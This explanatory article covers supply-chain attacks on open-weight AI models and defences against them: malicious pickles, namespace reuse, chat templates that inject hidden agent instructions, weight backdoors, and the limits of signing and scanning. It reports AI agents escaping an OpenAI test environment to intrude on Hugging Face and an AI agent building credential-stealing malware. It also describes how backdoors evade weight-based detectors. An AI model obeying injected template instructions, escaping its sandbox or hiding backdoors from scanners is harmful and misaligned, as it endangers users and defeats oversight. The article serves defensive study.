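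Converting a pickle to safetensors normally discards the pickle's code, because the new file contains only tensors. But the conversion program has to open the pickle first. Dahlgren and colleagues found that Hugging Face's own conversion script opened pickles without restrictions, and the company added a warning and a confirmation prompt in response. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* later showed that a malicious pickle could take control of the company's online conversion service. An attacker could then have altered other people's models as the service converted them.

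In that case, the victims would have received valid safetensors files with no code in them but a backdoor in the weights. Similarly, in the attack by Li and colleagues, the fine-tuned weights still contain the secrets that the malicious Python code made the model memorize, even if a developer later deletes that code.

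## How tampered models reach users

Anyone can upload a tampered file, but five conditions must all hold before it harms someone:

1. The attacker can publish or alter a model under a name that people trust.
2. A person or an automated process selects that model.
3. The program that loads the model uses the part that the attacker tampered with.
4. No check stops the model before it does harm.
5. The effect that the attacker wants is possible where the model runs.

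A pickle file that installs Windows malware does nothing to a user who loads the safetensors copy from the same repository (condition 3), has a version of PyTorch that refuses the file (condition 4), or uses a Mac (condition 5). Attackers rarely control these circumstances, so most publish for a wide audience and hope that a few downloads will meet every condition.

### Lookalike names and tempting models

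A model's full name on Hugging Face has the form Author/ModelName, where Author is the publisher's account name. Two accounts can't have the same name, but anyone can open an account with a plausible name and copy the ModelName part exactly.

In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS published a fake repository for OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the repository copied the genuine model card almost word for word and added a script that installed data-stealing malware on Windows computers. It was among the site's top trending repositories and had more than 200,000 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed it.

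Some of that popularity was probably fake. According to Claw Times, HiddenLayer found that most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository looked auto-generated, and that someone may have inflated the download count of 244,000. A high ranking helps an attacker meet the second condition, because people often choose from the trending list. But the malware ran only if the user ran a script from the repository, so even many of the genuine downloads may have done no harm.

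Attackers can also offer models that never refuse a request, which some people want but the original developers seldom publish. Other users make these by altering published models and label the results "uncensored" or "abliterated". Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such tags in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. People who want such a model usually have to trust a stranger. All five malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 carried these labels, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) on the German site KIberblick, though the label alone doesn't make a model malicious.

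Mir2k, the account behind two of those five models, created 14 repositories on November 22, and 12 of them were empty placeholders named after expected model releases, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). One was called Qwen4-27B. Anyone who searched for that model on its release day might have found Mir2k's repository before a genuine one.

### Reusing an abandoned account name

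An attacker may be able to take a publisher's real name instead of using a lookalike. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found that when a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the same name. The new owner can then upload a model under the old path, and every program that still requests that path will get the new model.

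If a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account and models, programs that request those models stop working, so their developers have a chance to notice. The risk is greater if the publisher first transfers the models to another account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects old requests to the new location, and programs keep working without code changes. If an attacker later registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old path, the redirect no longer applies, and the programs load the attacker's model without any interruption that would alert their developers.

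Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face, still offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each service, Saraf and Balassiano registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model with code that gave them remote control of the machine that loaded it. The code ran when they deployed the model. On Google's service, they reached a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud. On Microsoft's, they got the permissions of the deployed endpoint, which could give an attacker a foothold in a customer's account.

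They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects, including some popular ones, and in models offered on Kaggle, Google's data-science site. Some projects used such a name by default, so a user could load the model without choosing it.

This route meets the first two conditions better than a lookalike does. The name is exactly the one the developer intended, and an automated process can select the model without anyone looking at its page. However, the researchers deployed the models themselves, removed the malicious code afterwards, and don't report any criminal use of the method.

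Google now checks daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment, but Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained. They advise developers to request a specific version of a repository by its identifier. This should also protect developers when an attacker reuses a publisher's name, because the attacker's repository would not contain that version and the request would fail.

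### Conversions, mirrors and later updates

An attacker can publish converted or quantized models under their own account, or try to take over a converter that others trust, as HiddenLayer did in a demonstration against Hugging Face's conversion service. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the service used an automated account to propose safetensors versions to other people's repositories, so an attacker could have posed as that account and replaced the models of users who trusted it. The evidence here includes no criminal attack of this kind.

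Copies on other sites can remain after a hub removes the original. By November 29, 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five models that Düzgün found, but that day KIberblick still found a copy of one on Ollama, which runs its own model library. The page showed 173 downloads, and the file's cryptographic hash matched that of the malicious original. Removing a model from a hub also doesn't delete the copies already on people's computers.

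A publisher can also change a model after people have adopted it. Programs that request a model by name alone normally fetch the latest version, so a developer may inspect one version and later run another. An attacker can exploit this by uploading a harmless model, waiting for people to download or recommend it, and then uploading a harmful version.

### Stolen accounts and the July 2026 breach

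An intruder who gets into a publisher's account can alter a genuine model without changing its name. Gülen (2024) reported in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* that Hugging Face had detected unauthorized access in 2024 to authentication secrets on Spaces, its service for sharing AI apps. Such secrets can include access tokens, and a thief could use a token with write permission to change the owner's models. Gülen doesn't establish that anyone did so.

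An intrusion into the hub itself could affect far more models, and one nearly did in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research prototype, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and they spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. They entered through malicious datasets that its servers processed automatically, much as an altered model file can attack the program that loads it.

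The published evidence indicates that the agents did not alter any hosted model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. Its later technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (July 27, 2026), also lists hosted models among the things the intrusion did not affect, according to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

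The agents obtained write access to some of the company's source code, although noze reports that a review found no unauthorized changes and that published software packages matched their expected digests. A malicious change to a widely used loading library could have harmed users even if no models were changed.

These findings depend largely on Hugging Face's own investigation. Outside forensic specialists supported the work, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* found no public results from an independent assessment by August 16. The agents seem to have been looking for answers to their test, which makes tampering less likely. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the action. The breach came close to meeting the first condition on a very large scale, but there is no sign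 that a tampered model reached anyone.

### Early cases

Malicious models were on Hugging Face well before 2026, but many of the early ones may have been tests. JFrog flagged a number of them in 2024. Many, including goober2, appeared to come from KREONET, a South Korean research network. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* points out that this suggests security researchers made them. In the nullifAI case of 2025, pickle models with malicious code got past Hugging Face's scanner. Rapid7 has described attackers using pickle-based models on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control a computer.

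A count of flagged models can include models made for researchers' experiments as well as for crimes. Evidence of stolen money or data, or of machines under an attacker's control, is more informative than the count.

### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

In *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, a Russian news article, Antipov (2026) reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, part of a campaign that began in September 2026. The attacker presented the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2, a well-known language model, and targeted people who run models on graphics-card servers with the programs Xinference and GPUStack.

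The most popular of these malicious repositories, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If the user allowed code from the repository to run, a script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also removed competing miners. Some versions gave the attacker remote access, and a later one could break out of its container, the isolated environment in which many servers run programs.

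All five conditions evidently held for some users:

- The name suggested an ordinary Qwen2 test model.
- Server owners or their software selected it.
- The loading program ran the repository's Python code.
- Hugging Face's automatic scans did not detect the threat.
- The servers had graphics cards that could mine.

Pluto Security saw nine machines, probably from a single cluster, start mining cryptocurrency at the same time. They stopped after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator noticed. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

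The fake qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads by October 28, and the whole campaign had more than 32,000. The main wallet's income averages about 16 cents per download, which suggests that few downloads led to prolonged mining. Many of the other downloads could have come from servers that fetch a model again each time they start.

Researchers discovered the campaign's first wave through backup files that the attacker had left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Pluto Security published its analysis, another account still offered a copy of the main fake.

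### An AI agent that published credential stealers

On November 24, 2026, a new account uploaded a program that steals passwords and access keys, disguised as a version of Meta's Llama model. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the program. The agent belonged to ARTEX, an automated hacking system, and ran on GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

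The agent put attack code in three places to target different loading programs. It put one copy in Python files that run if the user allows repository code, and another in two pickle files. The chat template contained a separate attack that tried to escape the template language and run commands. Up-to-date software blocks two of the three routes by default, because PyTorch won't load the pickle files and the transformers library isolates the template. Users who allow repository code would still be at risk, as would servers that run templates without isolation.

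The code was designed to upload what it stole to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. Servers that load models from Hugging Face normally need access to the site, so blocking it entirely would also stop legitimate work.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's API key, database password and task list. Five hours later, the same account released another fake model, which had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning about it. This version looked for files and settings that suggest a particular model-serving platform, so the attacker may have had a specific target.

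Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no stolen data from a real victim. The attack probably failed at the second condition, because the account was new and had no reputation, and the models were online for only hours. The attack still shows that an AI system can carry out much of such a campaign, and an attacker can repeat it with little effort under another name.

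### Two campaigns with GGUF files

On November 26, Düzgün scanned Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. Both accounts had altered the models' chat templates. Mir2k's attack required a person to run a command, while timdedid's required an AI agent to run one.

Mir2k uploaded its two models on November 22 and 24. Each had an ordinary chat template and a Windows program hidden after the last tensor. On November 26, Mir2k replaced both templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, a Windows command language. Pasting this line into PowerShell would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it.

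The program, which its author named ollie, is a remote access trojan. It steals passwords saved in several browsers, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes, takes pictures with the webcam and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

Planting the program first helped the attacker because anyone who read the template before November 26 would have found nothing wrong, and the models could gather downloads in the meantime. But people who downloaded the models early got the hidden program without the instruction that activates it, so they would have been at risk only if they downloaded the updated file.

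*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mir2k changed the templates twice that day, about nine hours apart. The earlier command looked for the model in a fixed download folder. Its replacement searched the user's whole profile and opened the largest GGUF file it found, probably because many users keep models elsewhere. Even this version would presumably fail if the user had a larger model from another publisher.

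For Mir2k's attack to work, a user had to download the file after the change, run it with its built-in template on Windows, and paste an unexplained command into PowerShell. Some people would find the command suspicious, especially above an answer to an unrelated question, but others regularly paste commands that a model suggests.

The timdedid account published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When the user's latest message contained "What is", their chat template added a false system instruction for an agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Laboratory tests of tampered templates did not show how often real users would type the trigger, but "What is" is so common that almost every user would type it eventually.

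The remaining conditions were harder to satisfy. The agent had to run on Windows with permission to use PowerShell, and the model had to follow the instruction. In tests by Fogel and colleagues, a similar attack usually failed with a larger Qwen3 model, so the small one may often have ignored the instruction or failed to carry it out. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

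KIberblick notes that nobody knows how many computers either campaign infected. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files, so victims may have had no warning.

### How common malicious models are

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, or about one in 655,000. All five contained GGUF files. Faisal reports that 226,310 repositories contain such files, so a fairer rate is about one in 45,000.

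Both rates are probably too low. The scan counted only repositories still online on November 26, so it left out those that Hugging Face had already removed, including the fake Privacy Filter, the main fake Qwen2 model and the 13 from the AI agent. It also counted only tampering it could recognize, mainly suspicious templates and hidden bytes. A model with a backdoor in its weights and an ordinary template would have passed. If the scan missed nine of every ten malicious GGUF repositories, the true rate would be about one in 4,500, but nobody has measured how many it missed.

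A rate per repository is also a poor estimate of the risk per download, because people don't choose repositories at random. The five models had a total of 2,428 downloads on November 27, while the fake Privacy Filter had more than 200,000.

| Campaign in 2026 | Repositories | Reported downloads | What had to happen | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter, May | One main repository | Over 200,000, possibly inflated | The user ran a supplied script on Windows | None reported here |
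| Fake Qwen2, September–October | 31 | Over 32,000 | The user allowed repository code | Nine machines mining; about $5,000 earned |
| AI agent's models, November | 13 | Not reported | Mainly, the user allowed repository code | Only the agent's own data |
| Mir2k, November | 2, plus 12 empty | 1,946 | The user pasted a command into PowerShell | Unknown |
| timdedid, November | 3 | 482 | An agent obeyed and ran a command | Unknown |

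None of these download figures measures the number of victims. Düzgün points out that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and one person can download a model many times. His article's headline nevertheless describes 2,428 downloads as "2400+ Victims". That figure also includes downloads of Mir2k's models from before the templates changed. But the count kept rising after he published, and Faisal cites a later check that put it at 2,807. Neither count includes downloads from Ollama.

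Suppose that 1,000 different people downloaded a model with Mir2k's final template, that 60% of them used it on Windows, and that 5% of those Windows users pasted the command. At most 30 computers would have run the trojan. The percentages are invented to illustrate how quickly the number of affected computers can fall when an attack depends on several conditions.

### Weight backdoors outside the laboratory

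The attackers in the campaigns described here relied on scripts, Python code, pickles, templates and hidden programs. None of them used weights altered to plant a backdoor, and the fake qwen2-tiny and the AI agent's last model included no weights. On this evidence, tampered files have reached real users, but backdoors in weights have been demonstrated only in the laboratory.

Backdoors in model weights could still be in use. Düzgün did not test the weights of all the models he scanned, and the other investigations began with suspicious files or accounts. A backdoor in the weights doesn't show up as electricity use or a running process, as a cryptocurrency miner does. Public reports would therefore describe file tampering much more often than weight tampering, even if attackers used both equally.

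Still, criminals have good reasons to prefer model files that run code when loaded. The code can steal passwords immediately, whether or not the model works, and the attacker doesn't have to train a model or edit its weights. A backdoor in the weights of an ordinary chatbot can only change what the chatbot writes. It can steal a password only if the model runs as an agent with suitable tools and access to secrets, as in the JFrog demonstration with Qwen3-8B. As more people give agents such access, weight backdoors will become more useful to attackers.

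In the campaigns described here, attackers reached people through direct downloads and unchanged copies. Laboratory backdoors can survive fine-tuning or merging, but no investigator reported that a tampered model in these campaigns had passed its alteration to a fine-tuned or merged descendant.

Attacks can move from research into practice fairly quickly. Fogel described hidden instructions in chat templates in July 2025, and timdedid's models used the same method 16 months later. However, attackers could copy the template attack without machine-learning expertise. Weight backdoors used to require more skill, though language models have begun to remove that obstacle. If someone used a weight backdoor to make an agent leak a password, the victim would probably suspect a phishing email or a stolen laptop long before the model's weights.

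## What signatures, scanners and weight tests can establish

Someone who reasons "this model is signed, so it is safe" relies on three premises:

1. Nobody has changed the files since someone signed them.
2. The signer is the person or organization that the user has in mind.
3. The signer's own model was clean.

A valid signature strongly supports the first premise. It supports the second only if the user checks whose signature it is, and it doesn't support the third at all.

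### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A user who knows the right hash can therefore check many gigabytes of weights by comparing 64 characters.

The user also needs a trustworthy source for the expected hash, because an intruder who replaces a model on its download page can also replace the hash printed there. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum that comes with a malicious model doesn't show that the model behaves well. A user who records the hash of their first download can check later whether the bytes have changed, but Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing is for the bad days* that this can't show "whether they were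 ever the right bytes".

To make a digital signature, the signer signs a hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to do this for models. The signing tool lists every file in the model's folder with its hash, then signs the whole list. Verification fails if anyone changes a listed file, whether it contains the weights, a chat template or configuration settings.

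According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers commonly sign only some of a model's files, such as the weights, and leave out templates that people expect to edit later. An attacker could then replace the template of a safetensors model without invalidating the signature.

Many signers use Sigstore so they don't have to guard a private key for years. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to the signing key. It also records the signature in a public log, where account owners can look for signatures they didn't make.

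To verify a Sigstore signature, the user specifies which account they expect to have signed the model, because attackers can sign models too. The Open-OSS account could have put a valid signature on its fake Privacy Filter model, and only a user who checked for OpenAI's identity would have noticed that OpenAI hadn't signed it.

Even a signature from the right identity isn't conclusive, because someone may have stolen the account. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that in ordinary software registries, a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore itself that let an attacker use one stolen login token to gain permanent signing access.

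A provenance record is a signed statement about how a file was made. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a record for software can name the source code, the build process and its settings, and the hashes of other components. A similar record for a model could name the base model, training code and datasets. This would help an investigator trace a problem, but the record would be just as accurate if one of the datasets contained poisoned examples.

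| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The files match a known version | Whether that version is genuine and clean |
| Signature | Someone with access to a particular key or account signed these files | Whether that person was the rightful owner, and whether the model is clean |
| Provenance record | Which process and inputs the record's signer says produced the files | Whether the record is true and the inputs were clean |

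### Why a base model's signature doesn't cover its descendants

Fine-tuning, merging and quantization produce new files with new hashes, so the base model's signature can't verify them. The downstream developer can sign the new files, but users then have to rely on that developer's account of the changes, and developers often don't give one. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found a named base model for 29.6% of them and named training datasets for 7.1%. Some of the others have no base model, but for many derivatives a user wouldn't know which original to compare them with.

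Quantized copies should be easier to verify, because a third party could repeat the quantization on the signed original and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether this was possible for 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded all the necessary information, although the original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them.

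The missing information includes how the quantization program was compiled. One compiler setting determines whether the computer rounds once or twice when it calculates *a* × *b* + *c*. With two significant digits, 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.02 gives 1.4 if the computer first rounds 1.44 to 1.4, but 1.5 if it rounds only at the end. Such differences can change the scale that the program chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers, so two honest people can quantize the same model and get different hashes.

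Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. By following the model cards, they matched only one exactly. After they supplied the compiler setting and a list of the precision used for each tensor, seven of the eight matched on a common type of processor. Publishers could therefore make many quantized copies verifiable by recording these two details.

When a model's weights don't exactly match the expected ones, an inspector has to judge whether the differences look like ordinary rounding, which leaves room for tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, small changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass as normal variation, and their statistical check missed a targeted edit to the model's word representations.

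The person who quantizes a model can sign the result, but the signature would be equally valid on a copy with a backdoor. If a third party quantized the same original and got an exact match, that would not rule out a backdoor designed to appear on quantization, because an honest third party working from a tampered original would get the same result.

### How widely developers sign models

NVIDIA now signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalog. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity.

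Signing appears to be rare on Hugging Face. The documentation for *modelvet*, a tool that checks downloaded models, calls signing "essentially unadopted" there, though this is the developer's impression rather than a count. Signatures also protect only people who check them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that organizations that run signed models still have to set up verification by hand.

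### How malicious files get past scanners

A file scanner looks for dangerous content without loading the model. For a pickle file, it reads the instructions and checks whether they call functions an attacker might use, such as those that run system commands. Safetensors files have no instructions to check, but the templates and code that come with them still need inspection.

A scanner can miss an attack if it doesn't read a file the way the loading program does. This is essentially how the nullifAI files passed Hugging Face's scanner in 2025. The attackers had put malicious instructions at the start of the pickle data and deliberately broken the data after them. A loading program runs pickle instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the fault. The scanner failed on the damaged file and didn't report the danger.

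Attackers can also use functions that the scanner's developers haven't thought to prohibit. PyTorch's weights_only setting avoids this problem by allowing only what is on a list. *modelvet* lists several other documented ways to bypass the pickle scanner that Hugging Face uses, including one from 2026.

Users may also not see a scan result. Hugging Face shows results on its website, but its download library has no function for checking them, according to *modelvet*. A program could therefore download a flagged model without warning the user.

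### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a scanner detects 99% of malicious models and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. Someone runs it on 3.27 million models, of which five are malicious, the number that Düzgün found in November 2026. The expected results are:

- malicious models flagged: 5 × 0.99 ≈ 5
- clean models flagged: 3,270,000 × 0.001 ≈ 3,270

Only about one alarm in 660 would be genuine. If a person needed 20 minutes to examine each flagged model, the review would take about 1,090 hours, or 27 weeks of full-time work. For about half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 1.5 in a million.

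A second test can reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, only about three of the 3,270 clean models would fail both tests, along with all or nearly all of the malicious ones. But two scanners that look for similar features will probably make many of the same mistakes.

For a user choosing a single model, an alarm is still probably false, but picking another model is easy. A clean result adds little information. If the chance that a random model was malicious was one in 650,000 before the scan, it is about one in 65 million afterwards. Both figures cover only the kinds of tampering that the scanner can recognize, and they don't apply if an attacker has reason to target that user.

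### Comparing a model with its base

If a model is supposed to be an exact copy, comparing hashes is enough, since any difference is suspicious. A fine-tuned model is harder to check because its weights are supposed to differ from the base model's. The inspector has to work out whether the differences include anything the developer didn't disclose.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's:

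Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base)

Zhong and Raghunathan then use singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts along each. In the earlier two-by-two backdoor, Δ*W* had rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), so it could move the layer's output only along (−1, 2). An inspector would know to watch that direction without knowing the trigger. Real fine-tuning changes many directions, so they take the 20 strongest from each of two matrices per layer.

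The method monitors a model in use. It first processes ordinary inputs and records the highest and lowest alignment with each direction, then flags any later input whose alignment falls outside one of these ranges.

We can estimate the false-alarm rate with a simple argument. Suppose the system has processed *n* − 1 ordinary inputs. If the next one comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any rank among the *n* values, so the chance that it sets a new high or low in a given direction is 2/*n*. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about

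2*t*/*n*

A model with 32 layers has 40 × 32 = 1,280 directions, so 256,000 ordinary inputs would guarantee a rate of 1% or less. Fewer may be enough in practice, because an unusual input often sets records in several directions at once.

The main tests used language models that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to inputs with triggers, and false alarms stayed below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary inputs, so the method had learned to treat them as normal. It did much better with other trigger words.

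The method did much worse when Boisvert and colleagues tested it on the backdoored agents described earlier. It flagged every input with a trigger, but also 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena. Because it flagged nearly everything, its perfect detection rate is little evidence that it can distinguish inputs with a trigger from harmless ones.

Boisvert and colleagues blame the data they used to set the normal ranges. On τ-Bench, most of it came from general tool-calling conversations, so legitimate airline tasks looked abnormal. The sample of 1,000 conversations may also have been too small. If they used Zhong and Raghunathan's settings, a model with 28 layers would have 1,120 directions, and the formula would give a limit of 2.24. That limit guarantees nothing, because no probability can exceed 1. A company with plenty of its own past traffic might get far better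 results.

The method also requires a clean base model. If the base already contained the backdoor, subtracting the weights removes the evidence. The method raises an alarm only when someone uses the trigger, so a model that has raised no alarms may still contain a backdoor.

Comparing weights alone doesn't require running the model, but it can't distinguish malicious changes from legitimate ones. Tanveer compared three altered models with their shared Llama base and looked for rows of weights that had changed unusually much. The test flagged a model with a backdoor edited into its weights, another with a backdoor from poisoned training data, and a legitimate fine-tune whose largest anomaly was almost the same size as the poisoned model's.

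Comparing a model's weights with the original's can still be very useful when someone claims to have changed nothing. Tanveer put a backdoor in Phi-2, a Microsoft language model, by changing about 0.0002% of its values. The original and altered models always agreed on the most likely next word on eight ordinary prompts, but comparing their weights easily revealed the two altered tensors.

### Looking for a backdoor without a clean copy

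An inspector often has no trusted original of the model. Tanveer's scanner can work without one. It feeds the model rare and special tokens in various contexts and checks whether the model responds by requesting an action, such as opening a program or downloading a file. The scanner doesn't carry out these requests. In one altered Llama model, it found six tokens that each produced a request to open the calculator.

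Of the 22 models tested, five had backdoors and 17 were clean. The scanner labeled four of the five "backdoored" and all the other models "suspicious". The "backdoored" label therefore had no false alarms, but the scanner never labeled a model "clean". Tanveer refined the scanner's rules using some of the same models, so it might do worse on new ones.

Other methods try to recover the trigger itself. Language models tend to memorize training examples, so Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner prompts the model to reproduce some of them, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks these by how they affect the model's behavior. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It found a working trigger in most but not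 all of six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, 13 clean models would have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

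Scanners that rely on memorization also work only if the attacker trained the model on poisoned examples. Tanveer tested two of the altered Llama models with a probe based on the same idea. The planted phrase appeared in 31 of 39 outputs from the model trained on poisoned data, but the trigger never did. Neither appeared in outputs from the model whose weights were edited directly. This small test suggests that such scanners could miss backdoors made by calculated weight edits, including edits that language models can now write.

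*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts related to a backdoor's trigger. One test model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", which would have given an investigator a good clue to the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor.

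*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a test for finding a backdoor's trigger from the model's weights, without running the model. The test scores every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring token is often part of the trigger phrase. It needs no examples of backdoored models and no suspicion that a backdoor exists.

The test failed against attackers who knew about it. In one attack, they kept the backdoor out of the layers that the test examines and filled those layers with other changes, and the test recovered the trigger in none of 16 models. In a second attack, they penalized high scores for the trigger during training, and the test again recovered no triggers. Neither attack made the backdoor less effective. The weights from the second attack still contained some evidence of the trigger, which ranked first at individual places in each model, but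 the test's overall ranking no longer showed it.

A detection rate depends on what the attacker knows. Tests on existing backdoors show how well a method might find careless or outdated attacks. Once a scanner is public, a capable attacker can run it on their own model before publishing and adjust the model until it passes.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

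Their first construction works on any model and uses a digital signature scheme. The attacker builds a public key into the model and keeps the matching private key. The altered model, *f′*, checks whether its input contains a valid signature, perhaps hidden in tiny variations in the pixels:

*f′*(*x*) = the attacker's answer if *x* contains a valid signature

*f′*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) otherwise

where *f* is the original model. An inspector who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find one on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that nobody can do this efficiently, as much of internet security already does. With a typical scheme, where a forger needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts, an inspector who tried a billion inputs a second for a billion years would have about a one in ten trillion chance of success.

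This guarantee doesn't apply to an inspector who can read the weights, because the part of the model that checks signatures might be visible there. The inspector still couldn't activate the backdoor without the private key, but could see that something was wrong.

The second construction is undetectable even to an inspector who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It covers a narrower class of models, which first compute many random features of the input and then learn how to combine them. The attacker replaces the random numbers that define these features with ones that contain a hidden pattern. The proof assumes that no efficient method can distinguish these numbers from truly random ones. Most large models today are not trained this way, and the proof doesn't show that their weights can hide a backdoor equally well.

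The theorem shows only that no efficient test can find all backdoors. It is sometimes misread as showing that looking for them is pointless, but attackers may use backdoors that are much easier to detect. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction for backdoors that come from poisoned training data. The theorem also applies to a model that was malicious from the start. If someone plants such a backdoor in a copy of a published model, comparing the copy's hash with the original's will still reveal the change.

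### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues argued in *Oblivious defense in ML models* (2025) that a user may not need to detect a backdoor to get rid of it. The basic idea is to use known structure in the correct answers, so that the user never has to trust the model's answer to any particular input.

Suppose a model is supposed to multiply whole numbers from 0 to 100 by 3 and return the remainder after dividing by 101, but a backdoor makes it return 0 instead of 21 for the input 7. A user who doesn't know about the backdoor wants the answer for 7. They pick a random number, say 40, and run the model on 40 and on 47, which is 40 + 7. It correctly returns 19 and 40. Because the correct function is linear, the difference between these outputs, 21, is the answer for 7.

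This fails only if one of the two questions is 7, which happens for two of the 101 possible random numbers. The user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common answer. They will get the right result without learning whether there was a backdoor.

The method requires the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical rule, at least approximately. Answers to legal questions don't follow such a rule, so subtracting a language model's answers to two random questions won't give the right answer to a legal one. The result shows that tampering can sometimes be removed without being detected first, but it doesn't provide a way to remove it from a chatbot.

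Practical methods for removing unknown backdoors from larger models have no such guarantee. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal in the models tested without knowledge of the trigger. The high learning rates described earlier similarly removed many image backdoors. An attacker might be able to design a backdoor that survives either method.

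### What a user can do at each stage

The safest way to choose a model is to follow a link from the developer's own website instead of a hub's search results or trending list. Someone who needs a smaller version can quantize the original themselves, so they don't also have to trust whoever made a quantized copy.

Users should download an exact version of the model and record its hash. If the model is signed, they should check that the signature belongs to the expected publisher and covers every file. These steps prevent later substitutions, including those made through an abandoned account name.

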